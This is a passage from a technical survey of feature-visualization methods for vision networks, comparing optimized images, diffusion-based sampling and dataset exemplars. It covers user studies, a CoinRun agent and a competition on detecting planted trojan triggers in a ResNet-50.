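The matching loss for a class has no term for the class score, so the picture reflects everything that photographs of the class activate in the chosen layers. To focus on what contributes to an inner unit's activation, VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit before matching. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the unit's activation backward among the earlier activations that contributed to it. If the reference images for an ear unit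 activate an ear channel at 5 with relevance 0.8 and a grass channel at 6 with relevance 0, the targets are 4 and 0, so the new image needs an ear but no grass.

### How much VITAL inherits from its references

When Görgün and colleagues added relevance weights for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture concentrated on the cap. Without the weights, it showed more of the mushroom, including the stem. Those extra parts came from the references but apparently mattered little to the score. Görgün and colleagues still leave the weights out for classes by default, because people recognize whole objects more easily. They describe this as a trade-off with faithfulness to the network.

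Another experiment replaced some of a class's reference photographs with photographs from other classes. The share of VITAL images that CLIP recognized fell from 67% to 61% with 5 wrong photographs, 56% with 10 and 47% with 20. ResNet-50, the network under study, still assigned more than 99% of the images to the intended class. The references therefore affect how the images look in ways that the network's classifications do not reveal. A background shared by every reference, such as grass, is a harder problem than random wrong photographs because averaging the references will preserve it.

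For inner units, relevance weights can remove such a background if the unit ignores it and the relevance scores are accurate, but they cannot add anything the references lack. Suppose an ear unit responds equally to brown and white ears, but all 50 patches show brown ones. Relevance propagation can show that brown fur contributed to the activation in those patches, but not that white fur would also have activated the unit, so the picture will show a brown ear. VITAL thus avoids some of the accidental correlations in natural exemplars but keeps the bias in its selection of exemplars.

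Görgün and colleagues also visualized concepts, which are directions in a layer that another method had identified as important for a class. Grass was one of the top five concepts for both "rabbit" and "German shepherd". If the network uses correlated features such as grass as evidence for a rabbit, removing them from the image would make the explanation less accurate.

### VITAL's scores and user studies

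The table shows how often the studied network assigned VITAL images to the intended class and how often CLIP recognized them, with MACO images and real photographs for comparison.

| Network | VITAL, own network | VITAL, CLIP | MACO, CLIP | Photographs, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 66.6% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.97% | 63.5% | 7.2% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.9% | 58.7% | 9.3% | 70.6% |
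| ViT-L/16 | 99.8% | 68.2% | 3.9% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L/32 | 89.6% | 56.0% | 17.5% | 65.8% |

CLIP's scores are more informative than the studied network's own, because VITAL matches activations inside that network, which makes a correct classification there likely. DeepInversion, an older method that also uses feature statistics, reached 100% on ResNet-50, but CLIP recognized only 30% of its images. CLIP's scores show that an image depicts the class, but not that each visible part affects the unit.

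For 90 inner units of ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues compared the optimized images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. VITAL's AUC was 0.56, so its image activated the unit more than the photograph did in about 56% of pairs. MACO's AUC was 0.26. The comparison is demanding, but MACO's result is still surprising because optimized images usually activate a unit more than any photograph does. The mismatch between MACO's enlarged crops and the whole image may again partly explain the result.

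The main user study had 58 participants and three parts. In the first, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's pictures fitted the names of ten classes. In the second, they rated how well VITAL's and MACO's pictures for ten inner units matched real patches that strongly activated those units. VITAL received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods in both parts. In the third, participants described nine class pictures in their own words, and a language model scored how close each description was to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods. At the 5th percentile, its pictures scored about 0.5, against about 0.25 for the others.

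The free descriptions are the best evidence, because participants had no name or photograph to guide them. The second part favored VITAL, which builds its picture to match patches like the ones participants saw. A smaller study with 42 participants tested whether the pictures helped people predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. For nine inner units, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 Fourier method. Neither study tested how well people would have done with the real patches alone. VITAL needs those patches anyway, so it remains unknown whether its pictures help more than showing the patches would.

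### Steering an image generator through text

Large text-to-image models offer another learned constraint. DiffExplainer, which Pennisi and colleagues published in 2025, searches for a text input c that makes the model draw images with a high average activation:

maximize over c: E[s(x)], where x is an image drawn from p(x|c).

Here s(x) is the unit's activation and p(x|c) is the distribution of images the model generates from c. Zhou and colleagues ran the method with the words "photo of" followed by five adjustable vectors, which take the place of words but don't have to match any actual word. Gradient ascent changes the vectors while the image model stays fixed.

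The search can reach only images that the model generates from some text input. This works reasonably well for an output class, which has a name, but an inner unit may respond to a particular curve or mesh that no short description captures. When Zhou and colleagues applied DiffExplainer to features of DINOv3, the images often drifted toward subjects that appeared neither in the top photographs nor in the other methods' images. DEXTER, a related method, restricts the search further by allowing only real words. On one feature, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15.

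*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota et al., 2026) searches over text without gradients. A language model proposes a concept, an image model generates five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them is the concept's score. Given the earlier scores, the language model then proposes another concept, usually ten times in all. For one unit, the search moved from "pool table" to the higher-scoring "weightlifting". DiffExplainer, which uses gradients, often reached higher activations than LINE, but its pictures contained artifacts, so a gradient search can find unnatural inputs even when an image model generates every picture. LINE failed to find a feature for graduation attire because none of its starting concepts was related to it.

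The image model adds its own style. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared three image models on the same units and found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended toward photographic images, SDXL toward stylized ones and FLUX toward a cinematic look. The meaning of the images stayed much the same. Comparing several image models is therefore a simple way to identify details that come from the image model rather than the unit, though models trained on similar data may add the same details.

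### Selecting images or reweighting them

Zhou and colleagues argue that an explanation of a unit should be a distribution of images and not one image. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the unit's activation. Retrieval with a cutoff m corresponds to hard selection, written p(x | s > m), which removes every image at or below m and keeps the proportions among the rest. They propose the tilted distribution instead:

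q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is 0, q equals p. As β grows, images with higher activations become more common, but no image is excluded.

This formula answers a precise question: among all distributions with an average activation of μ, which stays closest to natural images? Zhou and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If r is any distribution with average activation μ, and q is the tilted distribution with the same average, then

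KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + βμ − ln Z.

The last two terms are the same for every such r. The first is never negative and is zero only if r equals q, so the tilted distribution has the smallest divergence, and hard selection with the same average can't have a smaller one.

If a unit's activation over natural images follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, only 0.135% of images exceed a cutoff of 3, and their mean activation is 3.28. Keeping only these images makes each one 1/0.00135, or about 741, times as probable, so the divergence is ln 741 = 6.61. Tilting shifts the distribution by β without changing its width, so setting β to 3.28 gives the same mean with a smaller divergence of β²/2 = 5.39.

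| | Cutoff at 3 | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| Divergence from natural images | 6.61 | 5.39 |
| Share of images below 3 | 0% | 39% |
| Share of images above 5 | 0.02% | 4% |

Zhou and colleagues describe three biases in hard selection: the larger divergence, the clustering of images just above the cutoff, and the instability when the cutoff moves. In this example, 28% of the selected images have activations between 3 and 3.1, and about half are below 3.2. Raising the cutoff to 3.1 discards that 28% and raises the mean by 0.09, whereas a tilt that raises the mean by the same amount changes the distribution by only about 4%. These percentages measure how much probability moves, not how different the images look, so replacing an image at 3.05 with one at 3.15 will not mislead anyone if both show the same things.

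A dataset can't supply the tilted distribution by itself. About 4% of the tilted images should have activations above 5, but only about one natural image in 3.5 million does. Weighting the images in a finite dataset by exp(βs(x)) doesn't solve this, because as β grows, nearly all the weight goes to the single most activating image.

As described earlier, regularized optimization has two problems. It uses a hand-made penalty in place of p(x), and it finds only the peak of the distribution.

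Text-guided generation keeps a learned p(x) but considers only distributions that some text input can produce. Zhou and colleagues prove that if such a distribution r reaches the required average activation, KL(r‖p) is at least KL(q‖p) + KL(r‖q), where q is the tilted distribution. In the Gaussian example, KL(q‖p) is 5.39, so if KL(r‖q) is at least 2 for every prompt that reaches the required activation, KL(r‖p) is at least 7.39.

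### Sampling with a diffusion model

To draw images from the tilted distribution, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Their model had learned from ImageNet and takes no text input. Their method, EnergyDPS, adds guidance from the unit to each step:

1. Predict the finished image x̂ from the current noisy image x.
2. Remove a little noise from x, as the diffusion model normally would.
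3. Compute s(x̂) and its gradient with respect to x, and add a multiple of that gradient to the image.

Different starting noise gives different images, so four runs show some of the variety in the inputs that strongly activate the unit. The method needs no extra training for each unit. It took 96 seconds per image, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. A search through ImageNet took 4252 seconds, though one search can find examples for every unit.

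EnergyDPS only approximates the tilted distribution. Exact guidance would account for every finished image that the noisy one could become, while EnergyDPS evaluates the unit on a single prediction. Suppose a noisy image could become either a cat or a car, and the unit responds at 10 to both. The prediction may be a blurred mixture that the unit does not respond to, so the guidance would not steer toward either. Zhou and colleagues also switch the guidance off whenever the activation passes a preset cap, a step that is not in the formula for q. The proof that tilting stays closest to natural images therefore does not guarantee that the images EnergyDPS produces do.

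### The test on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 randomly chosen features with high activations in DINOv3, taken from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, served as raters. For each feature and method, they saw a grid of four images without the method's name. They described what the images had in common and rated how clearly it was visible, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very clearly). The researchers had tuned all three methods to produce similar activations, with averages between 15.3 and 16.5.

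| Method | Human average | Range across human raters | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.31 to 3.57 | 2.90 | 3.09 |
| MACO | 1.92 | 1.02 to 2.77 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 1.31 to 2.24 | 2.14 | 1.90 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest score, but they disagreed about how much better it was. One rater gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The published human averages don't quite match the individual scores, which average 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. EnergyDPS ranks first either way, but MACO and DiffExplainer swap places.

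The MACO baseline may have been weaker than the original method. Zhou and colleagues describe their baseline as optimizing pixels directly, whereas the original MACO fixes the strength of each wave and changes only the phases. The raters also never scored the top ImageNet photographs, so the study can't show whether EnergyDPS explains a feature more clearly than those photographs do.

Images can share a clear subject that differs from what the feature detects. In another test, Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces. Its images for the same 100 features scored lower than the ImageNet model's but higher than MACO's on two automatic measures of image quality. A face model is a poor source of images for arbitrary features, so these scores must largely reflect how natural the images look. The human ratings could have a similar bias, although the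 raters were judging the shared subject, not image quality as such.

Many different images can also produce the same activation. Zhou and colleagues kept one feature's activation between about 16 and 18 while adding guidance toward a caption about a great white shark. As the images matched the caption better, their subject changed greatly, but the activation hardly changed. The researchers take this as a warning against using text guidance to study inner units. The result also suggests how much the diffusion model itself can influence the picture, since it too affects which of the equally activating images is produced.

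Whether the images show a clear concept depends on the unit as well as the diffusion model. When GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS images for 100 random neurons, 28% scored above the threshold for a clear concept, compared with 74% for autoencoder features. The diffusion model and the sampling method were the same, so the difference must come from the units.

Sampling images at several activation levels can also reveal changes that can't be seen in the top images alone. For one feature, low-activation images showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. At higher activations, a tennis ball appeared consistently while the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the top images might conclude that the feature detects balls and miss its weaker response to courts. This is one example, and photographs from different parts of the activation range could show the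 same thing.

### Patterns that natural images rarely contain

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favor natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. This follows from the formula for q, because if p(x) is zero for an image, q(x) is also zero, however strongly the image activates the unit.

Patterns that do occur in photographs can also nearly disappear if they vary little. Suppose, as before, that a unit adds the strengths of two patterns, u and v, with equal weights. Across photographs, u has a variance of 1 and v a variance of 0.01. If both follow normal distributions, multiplying p by exp(β(u + v)) shifts the average of u by β and the average of v by only 0.01β. The tilted images therefore show 100 times as much of u as of v, whatever the value of β. Photographs above a cutoff show the same ratio on average, whereas the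 best image of a fixed length contains equal amounts of both. A learned prior is better for finding out what usually activates the unit in photographs. To find out whether the unit would also respond to a strong v, the search has to leave the range of natural images.

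## What does each method show that the other hides?

A photograph that activates a unit may contain things that have no effect on it, as in the example of the dog and the tennis ball. An optimized image leaves out most of those things, but it may show only one of several patterns that the unit responds to.

### Baseball or stripes?

*Feature Visualization* uses four units from GoogLeNet's mixed4a layer to argue for optimization. For each unit, the optimized image and the photographs that activate it most suggest different things about what it responds to.

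| Unit in mixed4a | Photographs suggest | Optimized image suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Baseball | Stripes |
| 240 | Animal faces | Snouts |
| 453 | Clouds | Fluffiness |
| 492 | Buildings | Sky |

Photographs often show two things together, whether one is part of the other, like a snout and a face, or only behind it, like sky and a building. A small calculation shows how misleading this can be about what a unit responds to. Let s be the strength of a stripe pattern in an image, and b the strength of everything else that makes up a baseball. Suppose that across photographs, both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The table compares three possible units. The middle column gives the average b in photographs that activate the unit three standard deviations above its mean. The last column gives b as a multiple of s in the image that activates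 the unit most, among images for which the vector (s, b) has a fixed length.

| Unit | Average b in strongly activating photographs | b/s in the optimized image |
|---|---|---|
| f = s | 2.4 | 0 |
| f = s + 0.2b | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| f = s − 0.2b | 2.1 | −0.2 |

The photographs would look much the same for all three units. They would show baseballs even for the last unit, whose activation falls when a baseball is added, because the stripes that come with baseballs more than make up for the loss. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would not help, since the correlation would stay at 0.8. The optimizer can change s and b separately, so its images distinguish the three units.

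In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that optimization establishes a causal link, because everything in the finished image was added to make the unit fire more. This is nearly true of optimization with weak constraints, but less true of images from a generator, which may add feathers to a beak, or of MACO images, which must contain waves of every frequency. The four pairs are also only illustrations and don't measure how often photographs mislead. To confirm the reading of unit 492, a researcher could cover the buildings in its top photographs and check that the unit still fires, then cover the sky and check again.

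Optimization can also test whether two units that respond together on photographs can be activated separately. They may respond together because one depends on the other, or only because the things they detect occur in the same scenes. *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* (Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) uses optimization to find which combinations of activations are possible in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. It reports that this reveals dependencies between pairs of features that are difficult to infer from natural images alone.

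### Weaker responses and several facets

A sorted dataset also includes photographs that activate a unit only weakly. For unit 492, *Feature Visualization* shows photographs with the lowest, slightly negative, slightly positive and highest activations, with an optimized image at each end. Weaker responses can support an interpretation or complicate it. *Zoom In* describes a family of units that detect curves, each at its own angle. Photographs that strongly activate such a unit contain curves at that angle, and those that activate it moderately generally contain imperfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle. The optimized image alone could not have shown this pattern, which is what one would expect of a curve detector.

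Photographs also show a unit's facets, the visually different kinds of input that activate it. The output for "grocery store", for example, has to respond to both a row of produce and a storefront seen from the parking lot. Facets can differ even more. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes a unit in CLIP that responds both to photographs of Spider-Man in costume and to spiders.

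A single optimized image may show both facets of a unit or only one, depending on how the unit combines them. Let u be the evidence for a cat and v the evidence for a car. If the unit computes u + v, the gradient increases both, and the image mixes parts of cats with parts of cars. If the unit computes the larger of u and v, the gradient increases only whichever is larger at the start, so the image may show a cat and no trace of a car. Few photographs contain both a prominent cat and a prominent car, so the top photographs would look alike for the two units.

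A short list of photographs can miss a facet too. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs of cats and 10,000 of cars, with average activations of 10 and 8 and a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The expected number of photographs above 16.2 is about ten for cats but only 0.2 for cars. Most lists of the top nine would therefore contain no car, although the average car activates the unit 80% as strongly as the average cat. Looking further down the list solves this problem, because about one in eight of the photographs above 12 shows a car.

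### Dog heads or fur?

Unit 143 in mixed4a shows how the two methods can correct each other. Its ordinary optimized image contains a pair of eyes and edges that curve only downward, so a viewer might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. *Feature Visualization* then optimizes several images together and rewards differences between them. Some of these images have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upward, but they still share a texture like fur.

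The photographs broadly confirm that the unit responds to fur, but most of them would also fit a unit that responds to dog heads, since a dog's head is covered in fur. The most informative photograph shows a spoon whose texture and color are close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. Because the spoon has the texture without the dog, it helps distinguish between the two interpretations. But a researcher can't count on a dataset to include such a photograph, and might well have dismissed the spoon as an error if the optimized images had not already suggested that the unit responds to texture.

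### Cats, foxes and cars

Unit 55 in mixed4e, a later layer, is the polysemantic unit mentioned earlier. *Feature Visualization* optimizes several different images for it, which show cats, foxes and car bodies. *Zoom In* lists cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs for the same unit. The lists overlap but do not match, so neither is likely to be complete.

Photographs of cats and cars leave open whether the unit detects something they share, such as a rounded outline or a shiny surface. According to Olah and colleagues, the optimized images rule this out, because they contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on a person's judgment of what the pictures have in common. Shared appearance does explain some other odd pairings. The *Feature Visualization* appendix mentions units in the same layer that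 react to both satellite dishes and sombreros, which have similar shapes.

The appendix recommends checking diverse optimized images and photographs together from layer mixed4d onward, where units begin to react to unrelated things. By mixed5b, the last layer it covers, the optimized images are mostly nonsensical collages, and a viewer usually needs both kinds of image to identify any subject. Even using both could miss a rare stimulus. Olah and colleagues examined their curve detectors with seven kinds of evidence, including artificial curves and the network's weights, and still concluded only that any other stimulus must be rare or produce a weaker response.

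Another approach is to split a polysemantic unit before trying to interpret it. *PURE* (2024) does this for image networks by identifying the different circuits, or sets of connections, through which a unit becomes active. It separated the meanings better than activation-based methods did, as measured with CLIP. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups a language model neuron's activations by meaning and explains each group separately. These explanations matched the neuron's activations better than explanations written in a single pass.

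### Rewarding differences between images

The reward for difference that helped with unit 143 is called a diversity term. It compares images by which channels are active together in a layer. For image a, let aᵢ(p) be the activation of channel i at position p. The Gram matrix Gₐ has the entries

Gₐ[i, j] = Σ aᵢ(p)·aⱼ(p), summed over all positions p.

Written out as one long list, the matrices of two images can be compared by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. The search optimizes all the images at once to raise the unit's activation and the diversity term

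C = −Σ (Gₐ·G_b)/(‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖), summed over all pairs of different images a and b.

For example, a layer might have two positions and two channels, one for fur and one for eyes. Two images that show only fur, with an activation of 1 at both positions, each have the matrix [2, 0; 0, 0], so their similarity is 1. Adding an eye at one position in one image changes its matrix to [2, 1; 1, 1], and the similarity falls to 0.76. Moving the eye to the other position leaves the matrix unchanged, because its entries are sums over positions. The term therefore rewards differences in content but not rearrangements of the same content.

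But the example also shows how the diversity term produces artifacts. If the unit does not respond to eyes, adding one doesn't lower its activation but still makes the images more diverse. *Feature Visualization* warns that unrelated details such as eyes can appear only because the images have to differ. A detail in a strongly activating image may therefore have nothing to do with the unit. The argument about unit 143 is sound in this respect because it relies on eyes being absent, and a detail missing from a strongly activating image can't be necessary to activate the unit.

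The differences can also be unnatural. For a unit in mixed5a that responds to balls, the diverse images show several types but do not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. The diversity term rewards any difference between channel activations, whether or not it matches a difference between kinds of ball.

### Starting from groups of photographs

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues use a dataset to decide which facets to look for. For an output class, they record the 4096 activations that each of the roughly 1300 training photographs produces in a late layer. They reduce these to two numbers per photograph, keeping similar photographs close together, then divide the photographs into ten clusters. They average the 15 photographs nearest the center of each cluster and start activation maximization from that blurry average instead of from noise.

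For "bell pepper", clustering real examples and optimizing an image for each cluster gives separate images of a single red pepper, several yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. For "movie theater", it gives rows of seats and the building's exterior by day and by night. For hidden units, the clusters come from the 1000 images, out of 50,000, that activate the unit most. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, but from the third layer on the facets became more and more different.

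The starting image supplies much of the result, including the colors and rough layout, but it does not always determine the facet. When the search started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper, it produced an image of a whole one. Nguyen and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Stuffed and whole peppers may share too many details for the starting image to matter. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers. Or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that the search ends at one from almost any starting image. Only the second explanation would concern what the unit detects, so a missing facet is hard to interpret.

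Some hidden units were hard to separate into facets. For one unit, starting images of a white photocopier and a truck both led to what looked like a yellow dog. Another unit's picture seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. Its top 15 photographs included both, along with whales and sharks, so the researchers suggest that it detects "something underwater". They could not tell whether the unit mixes these subjects or the clustering failed to separate them. They also set the number of clusters by hand, and the method cannot show a facet that no photograph in the dataset contains.

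A confused optimized image can also accurately reflect variety in the images a unit responds to. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* tested this on five classes, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", whose optimized images did not show a typical whole object. The researchers moved the typical photographs from each class into a new class and trained a network on the divided classes. Images optimized for the new classes then looked typical. The method could draw a whole object when a unit's training photographs consistently showed one, so the earlier images probably reflected the mixture of photographs in each class.

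### Strengthening a unit in one photograph

A researcher may want to know why a unit responded to one particular photograph. The top exemplars may have activated it for another reason, and an optimized image may look nothing like the photograph. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, start the search from the photograph itself and alter it to raise the activation:

maximize over x: E[f(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖].

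Here x₀ is the original photograph, h gives the activations of a chosen layer, and τ applies the same random crop and added noise to both images. Each step averages over 16 such crops. The search uses the Fourier parameterization and needs no generator or specially trained network.

The image drifts far from the photograph when λ is zero and hardly changes when λ is large. If h is the pixels, the search spreads faint patterns over the whole image. If h comes from a deep layer, the search adds objects that aren't in the photograph, because many different images have similar activations there. An early layer works best because the changes then tend to exaggerate details already in the photograph. Using only small crops fills the image with tiny hallucinated objects.

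Starting the optimization from a real photograph can help explain a network's mistakes. The network had classified a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and strengthening the "truck" output turned the folds of a curtain into the side of a truck. But optimization can also add things that the network did not detect in the photograph. An iguana photograph strongly lowers the "school bus" output, yet raising that output draws parts of a school bus onto the iguana, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the original. A viewer could also overlook a feature that the network did detect, because a photograph that already shows the feature perfectly would not change.

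Hamblin and colleagues therefore combine the altered image with an attribution map, which estimates how much each area of the original contributed to the activation. They scale the map against values from many other photographs. Otherwise, the strongest area of every image would appear bright, even in images with no relevant area. Only areas that contributed enough remain visible, which should hide the school bus if the attribution map is accurate. In a small experiment, the altered photographs helped people predict activations slightly better than top exemplars did, but the researchers caution that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation.

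### Triggers that the available images lack

Exemplars can't show a response to something that no image in the collection contains. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether synthetic images can reveal such responses. They planted 12 faults, known as trojans, that each link a trigger to a wrong class in a ResNet-50. Because they knew the triggers, they could check whether an explanation was right.

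Planting a trojan meant altering or relabeling a small share of the training images and training the network further. Four of the twelve triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that makes the network answer "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as jaguar fur. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that makes it answer "cicada". On test images, the patches worked 92% to 98% of the time, the styles 82% to 100%, and the objects 31% to 43%.

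The researchers then used nine methods to produce images that might reveal the triggers. For each trojan, they made 100 images with each method and kept the ten that best met the method's objective. For each method, a separate group of 100 people saw the images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together, for a total of 1000 participants.

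*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best single method had an average success rate of 49% over the 12 trojans. Showing all the methods together did better, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods reliably revealed the style triggers. Feature visualization with a Fourier parameterization showed no convincing success on any type of trigger. Feature visualization did better when a small network generated the image, but only for the output class. Visualizing the inner units most closely linked to that class was less effective, perhaps because the network spreads its response to a trigger over many units.

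The other top methods optimize a patch that changes the network's answer when pasted into photographs of other things. This suits the task better than maximizing the class score, because the strongest evidence for "cicada" is a cicada, so an image optimized for that output is unlikely to contain a fork. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow had the same problem in the 2024 competition, where the ordinary features of a class tended to obscure the triggers when they maximized its score. Optimization can therefore miss a weaker cause of activation, much as a list of top photographs can.

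One of the best methods, SNAFUE, combines synthesis with retrieval. It first optimizes ten synthetic patches, then searches about 265,000 natural ones for those that the network represents most similarly. It tests the 300 closest and keeps the ten that best change the network's answer. The search can find real images that a ranking by class score would have placed far below photographs of the class itself.

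The 2024 competition used the same network and set a new record on the 12 known triggers. The winners, Yun and colleagues, trained an image generator to draw patches that change the network's answer without resembling the target class. Entrants also had to name four secret triggers, all ordinary objects.

| Entry | How it looks for a trigger | Secret triggers named |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Patches from a trained generator | 4 of 4 |
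| Nicolson | Scores words, without making images | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Pixel optimization with weak constraints | 3 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | Optimized patch, refined by a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| Nguyen, using SNAFUE | Natural patches similar to synthetic ones | 1 of 4 |

Both entries that named all four trojans compared the faulty network with one that had none. A researcher looking for an unknown fault may not have a clean network to compare against. Styles remained hard to find.

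These results show that optimization can reveal a trigger without any image of it, but they do not show how well exemplars would have done, because no group of participants saw the network's top photographs. Forks also appear in ordinary photographs, so someone who looked for photographs without insects that the network labels "cicada" might have found that trigger. Casper and colleagues add that planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find.

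### A network trained on one video game

Optimization can also fail where real inputs are informative. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a convolutional network that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The network's input is a 64 by 64 pixel image of the screen. Beyond the first layer, activation maximization produced only "featureless clouds of color".

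The researchers tried larger and smaller random shifts, a penalty on extreme colors, other objectives and combinations of channels. They also retrained the network with randomly generated characters and objects, added noise to its inputs and briefly tried adversarial training. None of this noticeably improved the pictures.

Real observations worked much better. Hilton and colleagues recorded a few thousand screens during play and used a factorization method to find directions that summarize the activations in one layer. For each direction, they displayed the screen patches that activated it most. Many of these sets of patches were easy to label, for example as coins, the left edges of boxes or enemies moving right.

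The researchers tested such labels by changing the network's weights so that later layers could no longer use a chosen direction. Removing the direction for buzzsaws, a type of obstacle, raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on other abilities. The patches had therefore identified something the network used. But the original network lost 32.2% of levels to buzzsaws when they were made invisible, so it must also have detected them in ways this direction did not capture.

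Hilton and colleagues believe that optimization failed because the game requires little visual ability. A network can recognize a coin from the arrangement of a few pixels, and this shortcut works when every input is a game screen. But optimization searches all possible images, including many that trigger the shortcut and look nothing like a coin. This explanation fits the failure, but the researchers did not test it directly, and they list the cause of the colored clouds as an open question.

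Patches of real screens can mislead in a game as well. The direction that responds to coins also responds to a white square in the top left corner, where the game displays the character's speed. The researchers discovered this by finding the strongest example at each screen position. A short list of the strongest patches overall could easily have shown only coins.

Real observations also became less useful when training was even narrower. Hilton and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two of the researchers judged how interpretable the networks' features were. On average, they considered 84% of features interpretable after training on 100,000 levels, but only 20% after training on 100. The judgments were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen. Still, the drop suggests that a network trained on too few situations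 may have few features that any examples could make clear.

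## Which method better helps people predict a unit's response?

Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict how strongly a new image will activate it. Several groups have used this idea to compare real dataset examples with optimized images. Participants study one of these two kinds of image for a unit, then say which of two new images activates the unit more. They have usually done better after seeing real examples, but the size and meaning of that advantage depend on how the experimenters chose the new images.

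### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* was the first such test of units in the middle of a network. Borowski and colleagues averaged the activation of each GoogLeNet channel they tested over all positions. Participants saw nine reference images with very high activations on one side of the screen and nine with very low activations on the other. Two new photographs appeared between them, one of which activated the channel far more than the other. Participants clicked on the photograph they thought had the higher activation and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. They had no time limit and saw the correct answer after each choice.

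The references were either photographs or images made with the 2017 recipe, including the diversity term to make the nine images differ. The photographs came from a set of 50,000 ImageNet images. The strongly activating query ranked between 91st and 110th in that set, and the other query was one of the 20 images with the lowest activations. Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could because they wanted an upper limit on how much each kind of reference helps.

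Ten people who already knew about convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They chose correctly 92 ± 2% of the time with photographs and 82 ± 4% with optimized images (margins are two standard errors). Without any references they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the optimized images helped a lot. But participants were more confident with photographs, and when they answered correctly, they did so about 3.7 seconds faster on average.

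A second experiment used 80 channels and 23 people, ten of them experts, and varied how many references each person saw. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, later repeated the first experiment online with 260 people and nine of the original channels.

| Experiment | References | Optimized images | Photographs |
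|---|---|---|---|
| First, in the laboratory | 9 high, 9 low | 82% | 92% |
| Second, in the laboratory | 9 high, 9 low | 72% | 91% |
| Second, in the laboratory | 1 high | 65% | 73% |
| Online repeat | 9 high, 9 low | 65% | 84% |

People predicted a unit's response more accurately with photographs than with optimized images in every experiment. With nine references on each side, accuracy was 84% to 92% with photographs and 65% to 82% with optimized images. The well-known figure of 82% for optimized images may therefore be higher than one should usually expect. The experiments used different people and different selections of channels, so one can't tell from the table which of these caused the drop below 82%.

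Photographs helped people more than optimized images did in most layers, with no clear trend by depth. Experts did no better than beginners, and both groups did better with photographs. The first experiment also included nine channels that the researchers picked because they seemed easy to interpret, most of them from the appendix of *Feature Visualization*. People did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen channels. The difference was significant only when the analysis combined results for photographs and optimized images, so choosing attractive examples for publication probably has little effect on how well people do this task.

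Accuracy varied widely between channels, which the averages don't show. For one channel, four of the ten participants answered correctly with optimized images and nine with photographs. For another, these numbers were reversed. Ten answers are too few to be sure about a single channel, but these cases suggest that the better kind of reference can vary from unit to unit. According to Borowski and colleagues, channels seemed hard when the references were very diverse, when they showed nothing people have a name for, or when the important detail was as small as an eye.

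### The same comparison in other networks

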